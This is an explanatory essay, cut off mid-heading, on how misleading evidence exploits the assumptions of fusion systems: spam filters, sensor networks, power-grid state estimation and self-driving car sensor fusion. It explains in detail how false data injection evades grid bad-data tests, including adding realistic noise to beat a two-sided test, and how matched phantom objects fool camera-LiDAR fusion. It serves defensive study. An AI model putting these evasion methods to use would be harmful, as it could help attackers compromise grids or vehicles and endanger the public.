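# How misleading evidence exploits the assumptions of information-fusion systems

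## How a fusion system weighs evidence and what it assumes

Information fusion combines reports from several sources, such as sensors, documents or people, into one estimate, belief or decision. A fusion system is any procedure that does this, whether on a computer or in somebody's head. For example, a driver might work out whether a mountain pass is open by checking a webcam, phoning a hotel near the top and asking a neighbour. Air traffic control uses a larger system. The FAA, the United States aviation regulator, defines fusion in its glossary as combining all available surveillance sources into "the display of a single tracked target". The sources include airport radar, long-range radar and the position each aircraft broadcasts, and the controller sees one symbol per aircraft.

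Combining sources helps because they fail in different ways. Fog can block a webcam's view, for example, but it doesn't affect a hotel's telephone. To draw a conclusion from several reports, a fusion system needs a model of how each report relates to the truth and how the reports relate to one another. Designers usually simplify this model by assuming, for instance, that errors are random or that one source's mistakes are independent of another's. An adversary who knows the assumption can supply misleading evidence, meaning input chosen to move the conclusion. This input can be a copy of something true, or a true report picked from many that point the other way. Security engineers call the points where an adversary can influence a system its attack surface, which in a fusion system includes both the inputs and the assumptions.

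### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, and it is simplest when one works in odds. Suppose the question is whether the pass is closed. The prior odds are the odds before a report comes in, and the posterior odds take the report into account:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a report is the probability of receiving it if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of receiving it if the rival hypothesis is true. If the hotel says "closed" on 80 per cent of the days when the pass is closed, and on 20 per cent of the days when it is open, a "closed" report has a likelihood ratio of 4. It changes even odds to 4 to 1, an 80 per cent probability that the pass is closed.

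A second report multiplies the odds again, but its ratio is harder to find. Strictly, one needs the probability of the second report given the hypothesis and the first report together, divided by the same quantity for the rival. Conditional independence removes the difficulty. Two reports are conditionally independent if, once the truth is fixed, one tells nothing further about what the other will say. The webcam and the hotel will often agree, since both respond to the state of the road; the condition is only that they have no other reason to agree. Where it holds, one can work out each ratio separately and multiply them all:

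posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each report then has a positive or negative weight, and the system adds the weights and compares the total with a threshold.

*The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015), a wartime text published long after Turing's death, illustrates the method with a man who may have died of heart failure. The man died in bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. The likelihood ratios of these facts are 8/3, 12/5 and 10. Turing assumes that the facts are independent both among people who died of heart failure and among people who did not, so he can multiply the ratios to get 64. He measures evidence in decibans, ten times the base-ten logarithm of the ratio. On that scale the facts score 4.3, 3.8 and 10, which add up to 18.1.

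If three people independently report that the pass is closed, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 4, the combined ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A driver who starts from even odds then arrives at odds of 64 to 1 that the pass is closed, or 98.5 per cent. But if two of the three were only repeating what the first told them, they would say "closed" after hearing "closed" whatever the state of the road. Each repetition therefore has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, and a likelihood ratio of 1. The correct odds are 4 × 1 × 1, which is 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. A driver who still treats the three reports as independent expects to be wrong once in 65 times but is actually wrong once in five.

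This mistake is called double counting. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) treats it as a long-standing failure of fusion that now also affects language models. The mistake is tempting because agreement between separate witnesses can be strong evidence. *Bayesian Epistemology of Testimony and the Analysis of Disinformation* gives the example of two people who independently offer the same telephone number for somebody. Even if neither is very reliable, they are very unlikely to have both invented the same digits. But their agreement establishes only that their answers have a common origin, which may be the person's actual number or a number both remember from a television commercial.

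### Why designers simplify

A full model of the dependence between reports would avoid double counting, but the number of probabilities it needs grows exponentially with the number of reports. Fleck explains in the lecture notes *Naive Bayes 1* that n yes-or-no reports have 2ⁿ possible patterns of interaction. For twenty reports, that is more than a million numbers under each hypothesis, while the conditionally independent model needs twenty. A Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which, is a compromise that leaves out most of the interactions. Even so, Lowd and Domingos note in *Naive Bayes Models for Probability Estimation* that the simplest table of probabilities for one variable grows exponentially with the number of arrows leading into that variable.

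The numbers a fusion system relies on can also be hard to estimate. *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (2013) says that dependence between attributes can be modelled, but that identifying the dependencies and estimating them from limited data is much more difficult. Even when the right model is known, computing with it may take too long. In *A Message Passing Approach for Decision Fusion in Adversarial Multi-Sensor Networks*, Abrardo, Barni and colleagues (2017) considered networks in which some sensors deliberately misreport to a fusion centre, the node that combines the reports. Earlier work had derived the best possible rule for such a network, but it is too complex to use when the centre must judge a long run of observations together. The 2017 paper proposed an approximation that made barely more errors than the ideal rule in simulations with short runs.

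The simple model is convenient, and it often decides well on natural data. A clear example is the naive Bayes classifier, which sorts cases into classes by multiplying likelihood ratios as though every attribute were conditionally independent of the rest. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, compared it with three more sophisticated learning programs on 28 data sets, from heart disease to chess endgames. It was more accurate than the decision-tree learner on 19 of the 28, and its average accuracy of 79.1 per cent was the highest of the four. It did this even though attributes in many of the sets depended strongly on one another, and the amount of dependence barely predicted how well naive Bayes did against the other programs.

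Their explanation is that a probability estimate can be wrong while the decision based on it is right. If the true probability of a class is 0.51 and the naive calculation gives 0.99, the estimate is far off, but the decision is still correct because both figures are above one half. They also worked through a case with two equally likely classes and three attributes, A, B and C, where B is a copy of A. If A alone gives odds of *a* in favour of a class and C alone gives odds of *c*, the correct rule chooses that class when *a* × *c* exceeds 1. Naive Bayes counts A twice, so it chooses the class when *a*² × *c* exceeds 1.

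These rules disagree only when A and C point in opposite directions and C is stronger than A counted once but weaker than A counted twice. For example, if A favours the class by 1.5 to 1 and C opposes it by 2 to 1, the correct odds are 0.75, against the class, but the naive odds are 1.125, in favour, so the naive rule gives the wrong decision. Such combinations are fairly rare, filling about 9.7 per cent of the square in a plot of the probability that A gives the class against the probability that C gives it.

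That tolerance applies only to decisions. If a system passes its probability to a later stage of processing, or to a person who must weigh it against the consequences of a mistake, it still passes on the 0.99.

### Random error and chosen error

The figure of 9.7 per cent is reassuring only if nobody picks the cases, and an adversary does. An adversary who controls attribute A can wait until the contrary evidence is only a little stronger than A, or act without waiting if able to make more copies of A. If the system counts odds of 1.5 to 1 five times, they become 7.6 to 1, enough to override contrary evidence of 7 to 1. As the number of copies grows without limit, C loses all influence and the region of wrong decisions grows to a quarter of the square.

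*Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* describes a smaller case of the same kind. Naive Bayes easily learns a certain concept, but adding a single redundant feature makes it misclassify one of the eight possible instances, no matter how many training examples it receives. An adversary can present that instance every time, however often it occurs naturally.

Computer security has had names for this contrast between random and malicious faults since 1995. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham (1995) discussed the short exchanges of messages by which machines identify one another. They wrote that a network under hostile control may give answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Such a network is Satan's computer, and an ordinary unreliable one is Murphy's. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*,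 used the same names to separate two kinds of engineering. Reliable software has to survive random faults, while secure software has to survive an intelligent opponent who arranges faults to do the most damage and can do so repeatedly.

For a system that adds or averages its inputs, the difference between random and adversarial error is easy to compute. If 100 thermometers are each wrong by one degree, high or low at random, the errors largely cancel and the average is typically wrong by about a tenth of a degree. If an adversary pushes all 100 in the same direction, the average is wrong by a full degree. The ratio is ten, the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows as the system takes in more of them. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (2018) reports much the same relation for image classifiers. The leading classifiers of the time withstood typical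 random noise better than worst-case noise by a factor of about the square root of the number of input values. Few adversaries control every input, and Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derived bounds for the mixed case, where the noise is worst-case only within a limited set of directions. As that set grows, the bounds move from the random result to the worst-case one.

The usual argument for fusing many sources is that their errors cancel. It gives no protection against errors that somebody has coordinated.

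### The good-word attack on spam filters

Spam filtering is an early and unusually well-measured example of misleading evidence exploiting a fusion system's assumptions. A naive Bayes spam filter treats each word in a message as evidence of whether the message is spam. The weight of a word is the logarithm of its probability in spam divided by its probability in legitimate mail. The filter adds these weights to the logarithm of the prior odds and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. "Viagra" has a positive weight, and a word typical of office correspondence has a negative one. Because the weights add, a spammer can offset the words in a sales pitch by adding words typical of legitimate mail, without changing the pitch itself.

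Adding words to a spam message can help or hurt its chances of passing a filter, depending on how the words are chosen. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. The filters were trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled and tested on 10,000 more from May 2004. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers had been padding their mail with random words for some time. Common English words helped, but a message needed roughly 900 to 1,900 of them. About 112 words were enough if they were much more frequent in news articles than in spam, and an attacker could compile a list of such words from public sources without sending the filter any test messages.

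The independence assumption is only part of the problem. The filter's weight for an innocent word came from old spam, written when spammers had no reason to use that word. Once they have a reason, the likelihood ratio no longer describes incoming mail. Lowd and Meek also attacked a maximum-entropy filter, which adds up its weights as naive Bayes does but fits them all together and does not assume conditional independence. In ordinary use it missed 31 per cent less spam than naive Bayes, but an attacker who could send test messages needed only 9 well-chosen words to fool it, compared with 29 for naive Bayes.

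Retraining on doctored messages restored both filters to about their original performance, and it was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. It depends on the filter's owner retraining faster than spammers can find new words, which they assumed and said they hoped would be the case.

### What an adversary can do

The spammer's added words are fabricated evidence because the spammer put them there only to influence the filter. An adversary can also copy evidence, withhold it or choose when it arrives, and these tactics require different checks.

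*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) studies fabricated evidence in networks whose nodes send yes-or-no decisions to a fusion centre. Some nodes are Byzantine, meaning that an adversary controls them and they can report anything. Abrardo and colleagues confirmed that a Byzantine node does not always do best by reporting the opposite of what it observes, and that in some cases it does better to make its reports as uninformative as it can. The likelihood ratio suggests why. If the centre knows that a source is wrong four times in five, a "yes" from it has a ratio of 1/4, so the centre can treat it as evidence for "no". A source that is right half the time has a ratio of 1, so its reports give the centre no information. The optimal fusion rule in the 2025 paper also relies on an assumption, since it uses prior information about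 the Byzantine nodes, such as their average or maximum number.

An adversary can cause the driver's error of 64 to 1 on purpose, without inventing new content, by copying one report so that it looks like several. *Bayesian Epistemology of Testimony and the Analysis of Disinformation* describes the old technique of planting rumours by word of mouth in selected groups, so that people heard the story from many acquaintances and could not trace it back. Sharing on social media now has the same effect with less effort. Some designers leave it to the user to detect copied reports. *A Target Classification Decision Aid* (2013), on a program that combines bodies of evidence to identify a target, explicitly assumes that the human operator can tell when two intelligence reports quote the same source, but an adversary who copies well makes that assumption false.

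Withholding evidence can also mislead a fusion system. Suppose there are ten honest reports. Three favour a hypothesis with a likelihood ratio of 4 each, and seven oppose it with a ratio of 1/4 each. Starting from even odds, the ten together put the odds at 256 to 1 against the hypothesis. An adversary who lets only the three favourable reports through changes the odds to 64 to 1 in favour, and inspecting those reports won't reveal the manipulation because they are honest. Anderson and Needham describe a commercial example from satellite television. When a customer stopped paying, the broadcaster sent the decoder a message to disable the customer's card. Pirates replaced a chip in the decoder with one that blocked this particular message, so the card kept working.

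The last manipulation exploits timing. *Attacking authentication protocols* (1996) defines a freshness attack as one in which an intruder records a message from an earlier exchange and replays it in the current one. The message is genuine and was true when first sent, but a replayed position report from an hour ago shows a vehicle where it no longer is. Time stamps help only if the system handles them carefully. In one protocol that Anderson and Needham analyse, a trusted server put a new time on each key it passed along, so an intruder could keep an old key looking fresh by repeatedly sending it back to the server.

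In practice, adversaries mix these methods. *Validation of Information Fusion* (2016) considers a company commander whose opponent hides some real information and plants some false information. The commander's wrong picture of the battlefield is more dangerous because the opponent can partly predict it and plan around it.

### What an adversary may know

How precisely an adversary can target a system depends on what the adversary knows about it. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, classifies attacks on machine-learning systems by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its model and training data. A black-box attacker has little or none, and can at most submit inputs and observe the results. Gray-box attackers fall in between and may, for example, know a model's design but not its parameters. NIST considers black-box attacks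 the most practical, and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. It also distinguishes attackers who can alter a system's training data from those who can alter only the inputs it receives once in use.

The spam experiments show roughly how much knowledge of a filter helps an attacker. Against naive Bayes, an attacker with no access to the filter needed to add 112 words. Sending about 3,000 test messages reduced that number to 59, and sending about 62,000 reduced it to 29. Even knowing every weight in the filter could not have reduced it below eight, because the most innocent word supplied only 13 per cent of what the typical blocked message needed to get through. Lack of knowledge therefore multiplied the attack budget, the number of inputs an adversary must add or change, by at most 14, an increase a spammer could manage.

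Secrecy also protects the wrong part. An operator can hide weights and thresholds, but the general method is usually in the textbooks, and the assumptions come with it. Anderson and Needham concluded that designers should be explicit about their starting assumptions, including any that an attacker could use. For seven kinds of fusion system, the assumption that matters most to an adversary is short enough to write on one line:

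- Power grids: the errors in meter readings are random.
- Vehicles: different sensors will not be wrong together.
- A statistical survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in homes: nobody has selected the data that the analyst sees.
- Community Notes, the crowd fact-checking programme of the social network X: a person's past ratings show that person's viewpoint.
- News reports: outlets that repeat a claim have each confirmed it.
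- AI search assistants: the documents retrieved are a fair sample of those that exist.
- Military intelligence: a source remains as reliable as it has been.

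## Power grids: measurement errors assumed to be random

Power grid operators learn the grid's condition mainly from meters. These measure the power flowing along lines, the power entering or leaving each bus (a junction of lines, generators and customers), and the voltage there. Every reading is slightly wrong, and meters occasionally fail. State estimation fuses the readings into an estimate of the grid's state, which is a list of the voltages at all the buses. From the state, the control centre can calculate the flow on any line, even one without a meter. Operators then work out what would happen if, for instance, a generator broke down, and may raise another generator's output in advance.

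State estimation checks for bad readings by comparing the readings with one another. This works well against broken meters, because their errors are unrelated to the physics of the grid. But an adversary who knows the physics can choose errors that are consistent with it and so pass the check.

### The estimate and the bad-data test

The full equations for alternating current are nonlinear. Solving them can take a computer a long time, and sometimes it finds no solution, so engineers also use a linear approximation, the DC model. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, studied attacks in this model, which relates the readings to the state by

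z = Hx + e

Here z lists the m readings, x the n unknown state variables and e the meter errors. In the DC model the state variables are voltage angles, which describe the timing of the alternating voltage at each bus. H is a table with a row for each reading and a column for each state variable. The grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines determine the entries. There are more readings than unknowns, so the readings can contradict one another.

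The control centre looks for the state that fits the readings best. It takes the difference between each reading and the value that a candidate state predicts, squares it, and divides by the variance of that meter's error, so that accurate meters count for more. The weighted least-squares estimate, x̂, is the state that makes the sum of these terms smallest:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W is a diagonal table that holds one divided by each meter's error variance.

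The residual of a reading is the reading minus the value that x̂ predicts for it. The bad-data test uses the weighted sum of the squared residuals:

J = (z − Hx̂)ᵀW(z − Hx̂)

If the errors are independent, normally distributed and have the variances the engineers assumed, J follows the chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. Its average is m − n, the number of surplus readings. Engineers choose a threshold that J rarely exceeds when the readings contain only such errors, say 5 per cent of the time, and the system raises an alarm when J is above it. Filters that track a moving object's position use similar tests.

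The smallest case has one unknown, the flow on a line, and two meters that read it. Suppose each meter's error has a standard deviation of 1 megawatt. The best estimate is then the average of the two readings. There is one degree of freedom, so the 5 per cent threshold is 3.84.

- The meters read 101 and 99. The estimate is 100, the residuals are 1 and −1, and J is 2, so there is no alarm.
- An attacker adds 5 to the first meter. The readings are 106 and 99, the estimate is 102.5, the residuals are 3.5 and −3.5, and J is 24.5. The alarm goes off.
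- An attacker adds 5 to both meters. The readings are 106 and 104, the estimate is 105, the residuals are 1 and −1 again, and J is still 2. The estimate has moved by 5 megawatts and there is no alarm.

In this example, J is half the squared difference between the two readings, so adding the same amount to both does not change J.

### Why the residual does not change

Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that the same thing is possible on any grid in the linear model, and named it a false data injection attack. The attacker first chooses c, the error to introduce into the state, and then adds the vector a = Hc to the readings. The control centre receives z + Hc and applies the usual formula. Because the formula is linear, the new estimate is the old one plus an extra term:

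x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc = x̂ + c

The product HᵀWH cancels against its own inverse and leaves c. The new residual is therefore

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. J stays the same however large c is, so if the original readings passed the test, the altered ones pass too. With two meters on one line, H is a column of two ones and c is 5, so the attacker adds 5 to each.

Since z = Hx + e, the altered readings equal H(x + c) + e, which is what the same meters, with the same errors, would have sent if the grid had been in state x + c. No test that uses only the readings and H can therefore distinguish an attacked grid in state x from an unattacked grid in state x + c.

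By the 1980s, power engineers knew that several bad readings can interact so that a good meter ends up with the largest residual, and they had devised methods for finding the bad readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter pointed out that all these methods use the same test to decide whether to search: they check whether the size of the residual exceeds a threshold. An attack that leaves the residual unchanged therefore does not trigger the search.

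The attacker can also exploit the test's tolerance. With untampered readings, J is usually somewhat below the threshold, so a change that does not quite fit the physics can raise J without exceeding the threshold. This method can introduce only a bounded error, but it works even when the attacker controls too few meters for an exact attack.

### What the attacker needs

This white-box attacker must know H and control enough meters, both of which are difficult. H depends on the grid's layout, which changes often through maintenance and breakdowns, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in guarded substations, so the attacker must enter the substations or change the readings on their way to the estimator.

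Each nonzero entry of Hc corresponds to a meter that the attacker must alter, so an attack needs fewer meters when Hc has more zeros. An attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always construct an attack, whichever meters they are. For the IEEE 300-bus system, a standard model grid for simulations, H has 1,122 rows and 300 columns, so this guarantee requires 823 meters. But an attacker who can choose the meters needs far fewer. Liu, Ning and Reiter found that four were enough to introduce some error, in this system and in four smaller ones, and that a computer could identify a suitable set in about a tenth of a second. At most 27 meters were enough to put an error of the attacker's choice into any single state variable.

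The number is small because H consists mostly of zeros. Each bus connects directly to only a few others, so a change in its voltage angle affects only nearby meters. Even in a grid with over a thousand meters, only a small group of them provides a check on any one part.

Later work has reduced what the attacker must know. *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the linear model with a flow meter on every line, the residual test checks only whether the readings are consistent around the grid's loops. The flow on a line multiplied by the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current) gives the difference in voltage angle between its two ends, and these differences must add up to zero around any closed loop. A line that belongs to no loop has no such constraint, so the test accepts any flow reading on it. An attacker who knows the loops and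 the relative reactances of the lines in them can construct every undetectable attack without knowing the rest of H. Finding all of these attacks requires at least this much knowledge, but finding just one can require less, and earlier methods had already found some undetectable directions from recorded readings alone.

### Protecting selected meters

If the operator in the two-meter example secures one of the meters, this attack no longer works. The attacker can still add 5 to the other meter's reading, but no single change in the flow would change one reading by 5 and the other by 0, so J rises.

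The same reasoning applies to a whole grid. The attacker's change must be zero at every secured meter, so c must have no effect on any of them. If the secured meters are enough to determine the state, only c = 0 meets this condition, and no undetectable attack is possible. If they are not enough, some nonzero c also meets it, and an undetectable attack is possible. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting a set of basic measurements, which is a minimal set that determines the state, is necessary and sufficient for detecting these attacks.

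Full protection is expensive because it requires securing at least as many meters as there are state variables, which means 300 of the 1,122 meters in the large test system. An operator may prefer to protect only certain state variables with as few meters as possible. Bi and Zhang (2013), in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, showed that finding the smallest set of meters is a variant of the Steiner tree problem, in which a given set of points must be connected using the least total edge weight. They offered an exact method and a faster approximate one. For operators who can't afford that many meters, *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) describes a greedy algorithm for choosing a partial set, which can make an attack harder but doesn't rule one out.

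### Physically possible readings under alternating current

Liu, Ning and Reiter cautioned that the DC model becomes inaccurate for large grids and that attacks based on it might have limited effect there. In the full equations, the readings are z = h(x) + e, where h is nonlinear, and adding Hc generally changes the residual. For some years this seemed to be a practical obstacle, at least for an attacker without a model of the grid.

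In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) explain why it gives little lasting protection. They treat a complete set of m readings as one point in m-dimensional space. The points consistent with the laws of alternating current form a curved surface in that space. J is the squared distance from the readings to the nearest point of the surface, measured in units of meter error. In the two-meter example, the surface is the line on which both readings are equal. Moving the readings along the surface takes them no further from it, so J can't reveal the move. The same limit applies to any detector that relies on distance from the surface, including one that has learned the surface from data.

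To show that an outsider could exploit this, Xiao and Weng trained an autoencoder on recorded readings. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. They built the general form of the power-flow equations into the network, since every grid shares that form, with products of voltages and the sines and cosines of angle differences. The attacker still did not know the grid's line parameters. To make an attack, they shifted the compressed numbers, used the network to calculate how the readings would change, and added that change to the real readings.

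The simulations covered six IEEE systems with 14 to 200 buses, using 1,440 recorded snapshots for each and meter errors of 2 per cent. With the chi-squared test set to accept 95 per cent of genuine data, 95.1 per cent of the attacked data passed, so the test raised an alarm about as often as it does when there is no attack. A shift one tenth the size passed 97.0 per cent of the time, and a shift three times the size passed 92.4 per cent of the time. Larger shifts are more likely to be detected because a network trained on limited data only approximates the surface.

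An attack is harder when the attacker controls only some of the meters, because the others still report the real flows. On the 14-bus system, the pass rate fell slowly and then sharply as Xiao and Weng reduced the number of meters the attacker controlled. In *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who had no model of the grid, a 300-bus system, and controlled 10, 30, 60 or 100 per cent of its sensors. Averaged over the four cases, 83 per cent of the attacks passed the chi-squared test. The rest, about one in six, set off the alarm, which might deter an attacker who needs to stay hidden for days.

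### Readings with too little noise

The usual test raises an alarm only when J is too large, because a broken meter increases J. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) found that some machine-generated attacks make J too small.

In one type of attack, the attacker trains a neural network to produce synthetic readings that replace the real ones. The network learns to minimise the squared error between its output and recorded readings. The output that minimises this error is an average over all the readings that could go with the network's input. Random meter errors largely disappear from such an average, so the synthetic readings satisfy the grid's equations suspiciously well, more exactly than real readings ever do.

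A suspiciously close fit can be detected only when there are many surplus readings. Two untampered meters on the same line will often agree closely by chance, so a small J there is not evidence of tampering. The 14-bus system in these experiments had 68 readings and 27 state variables, which leaves 41 degrees of freedom. With untampered data, J lay between 25.0 and 59.7 in about 95 per cent of cases, so a value of 5 would be extremely unlikely.

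Liu, Wu and Liu's remedy is a two-sided test, which raises an alarm if J is above or below the range expected from honest data. They tried it on three machine-generated attacks, using simulated data based on load records from Texas.

| | 14-bus system | 118-bus system |
|---|---|---|
| Median J, honest readings | 40.2 | 354.7 |
| Median J, attacked readings | 1.9 to 10.0 | 8.0 to 16.0 |
| Attacks detected by the usual test | 1 to 5% | 2 to 5% |
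| Attacks detected by the two-sided test | 89 to 93% | 99% |
| False alarms, two-sided test | 4.0% | 4.1% |

The improvement requires almost no extra computation, since the control centre already calculates J. It also needs no examples of attacks, an advantage over trained detectors. *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (Abdulin and Narimani, 2026) presents a trained detector that reached an F1 score of up to 0.94 on the 118-bus and 300-bus systems. (F1 is 1 for a detector that catches every attack and raises no false alarms.) But a trained detector may fail on attacks unlike its examples. Liu, Wu and Liu trained a neural network on older attacks, which shift one or two state variables by 5 per cent. It detected those almost perfectly but scored zero against all three machine-generated attacks on both systems. Standard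 outlier detectors did no better than chance, because they flag data far from the normal range and the readings in these attacks are too close to its centre.

The two-sided test still depends on assumptions about ordinary measurement noise. When Liu, Wu and Liu gave the meters errors that were correlated or did not follow the bell curve, detection of one attack on the 14-bus system fell to between 70 and 88 per cent. Their follow-up, *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026), tested detection when operators switch lines in or out. A rule based on J and trained on one layout kept an average F1 above 0.98 on other layouts, in four systems with 14 to 118 buses. But with correlated noise, a version calibrated only on attack-free data scored about 0.64. This is a serious limitation because meters in one substation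 may well share a source of error.

The follow-up also measured the damage, which can be significant even when J is small. On the 14-bus system, the attack typically changed the estimated flow on the worst-affected line by 4.9 megawatts, or about 16 per cent. The ordinary error on that line was 0.3 megawatts.

### An attacker who adds realistic noise

An attacker who knows about the two-sided test could try to evade it by adding the missing noise to the synthetic readings. The effect follows from the mathematics of the follow-up paper. Honest readings have an average J of m − n. If the errors in the synthetic readings have only a fraction s of the proper variance, and no systematic bias, their average J is s × (m − n), which leaves a gap of (1 − s) × (m − n). On the 14-bus system, the honest average was near 41 and the attacked values clustered near 8, consistent with an s of about one fifth.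 Adding random errors of the right size raises s to 1 and removes the gap. The readings are then a physically possible state plus ordinary meter noise, and the two-sided test would flag them no more often than honest data, about 4 times in 100.

For the typical J to stay within the honest range on the 14-bus system, the standard deviation of the added noise must be within roughly 20 per cent of the true value. The margin is about 7 per cent on the 118-bus system, where J varies less in proportion to its average. The attacker therefore has to estimate the noise more precisely on larger grids, but in these studies the attacker has a long record of past readings from which to do so.

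The network's accidental errors are not enough to disguise an attack. Liu, Wu and Liu looked for a point at which an attacker could stop training the network early, while its errors were still large enough to keep J in the normal range, and found none. Whenever the usual test had become nearly useless, the two-sided test still caught at least 73 per cent of the attacks. The study leaves deliberately added noise to future work. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks*, had already described an attack with added Gaussian noise, intended to resemble the errors of real sensors. Their proposed defence uses the operator's knowledge of the grid's loops, which should be better than anything an outsider can infer from readings.

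An attacker can also avoid the problem by altering the real readings instead of replacing them. The original attack adds Hc to real readings, so their noise remains and J does not change. Xiao and Weng also add their change to real readings. A complete snapshot recorded on another day would contain real noise too, and would pass both sides of the test if the layout had not changed since. The two-sided test is worth having because it takes little computation, but it detects careless forgery, and to detect careful forgery the operator needs information that the attacker cannot alter, such as secured meters or an independent measurement of the state.

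### Evidence from working grids

All these results come from simulations, and none of the papers documents a false data injection attack on the state estimation of a working grid. The real incidents they cite are of other kinds. Xiao and Weng mention Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran, and Triton, malware that attacked industrial safety systems. Li and colleagues mention a recent cyberattack on the Polish power grid but do not describe it as involving false data.

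These incidents show that intruders can get into industrial control systems, but not that anyone has combined such access with the knowledge needed to alter a set of readings consistently, or that operators would have believed the result. Liu, Ning and Reiter noted that experienced staff might notice something odd that the software fails to detect. But a successful attack of this type would not set off a bad-data alarm, so the lack of a documented case is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an attack that causes an obvious fault.

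## Vehicles: sensors assumed not to be wrong together

A self-driving car must detect what is around it and locate itself on the map, and no single sensor can do either in all conditions. Cameras record colour and fine detail but need light. LiDAR uses laser pulses to measure distances and build a three-dimensional cloud of points, but rain and fog scatter the pulses. Radar works in the dark and in bad weather but returns far fewer points. GPS gives an absolute position, but its signals can bounce off buildings. Engineers combine these sensors expecting that if one gives a false reading, the others will outweigh it.

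Checking one sensor against another works only if they fail separately. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each report a nonexistent obstacle in one frame out of a thousand. If their errors are independent, both will do so in the same frame only once in a million frames. If the errors share a cause, this could happen as often as once in a thousand. Some shared causes are natural, such as fog, which degrades both cameras and LiDAR. An adversary can add others that would never arise by accident. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) puts combined faults in their own category and notes that nobody had catalogued them systematically. It also points out that fusion can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying which one is degraded.

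### Early and late fusion

Cars can combine camera and LiDAR data at different stages. In late fusion, one program detects objects in the camera image, another detects objects in the LiDAR points, and the system compares the two lists. In early fusion, the system merges the data before detecting any objects. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) describes a common version of early fusion. The system uses the known positions and angles of the two sensors to calculate which image pixel each LiDAR point falls on. It attaches that pixel's visual features to the point, and a neural network then searches the combined data for cars and pedestrians.

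With late fusion, a false object in one stream makes the sensors disagree, and the designer has to decide how the car should respond. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, an attacker can hide a real obstacle by disrupting one sensor, but if it brakes when either sensor reports one, an attacker can create a phantom obstacle by fooling just one. Early fusion has no separate lists to compare, so it relies on what the network has learned about how real objects look in the merged data. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars, concludes that current fusion algorithms can't handle disruption of either the raw data or the finished detections.

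### Matching false evidence in two sensors

Khan and Hasan tested what happens when the sensors agree on something false, whereas most earlier attacks on fusion tried to make the sensors disagree. They took 400 scenes from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, and added a picture of a car or a pedestrian to each camera image and a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR data, at the same place 20 to 40 metres ahead. They then gave the altered data to an early-fusion system built on the PointPillars object detector. An attempt succeeded if the system reported the right type of object in the right place with a confidence above 0.5.

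The system accepted the phantom object in 342 of the 400 scenes (85.5 per cent). It accepted 176 of the 200 phantom cars and 166 of the 200 phantom pedestrians. The median confidence was 0.79 for the accepted cars and 0.56 for the accepted pedestrians. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.56 would therefore have removed about half of the accepted phantom pedestrians, but probably some real ones too.

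Khan and Hasan simulated the attack by inserting the readings that successful physical attacks on the two sensors would produce. They did not build the equipment. In traffic, an attacker would have to deceive both sensors within about a tenth of a second and keep the false readings aligned while the car moved, whatever the light and weather.

The study also reports no control in which only one of the two streams contained the phantom. This omission is significant because PointPillars began as a detector for LiDAR points alone, so the LiDAR cluster may have been mostly responsible for the result. The 85.5 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that the system accepts consistent false data, but only weak evidence of how much the consistency contributed.

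The theoretical argument is stronger than the experiment. Early fusion pairs points with pixels by geometry, so false points that fall on false pixels are paired just as a real pedestrian's would be. Agreement between the sensors is weak evidence that the pedestrian is real, because an attacker who controls both would produce it too.

An attacker may not need two coordinated devices. Khan and Hasan cite 2021 work by Cao and colleagues, and a later study from 2024, on single physical objects that interfere with both sensors, such as a 3D-printed object designed to fool both a camera and a LiDAR. Both sensors measure the same surface, so one misleading shape can cause both errors without the attacker having to synchronize anything.

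### When the camera outweighs the radar

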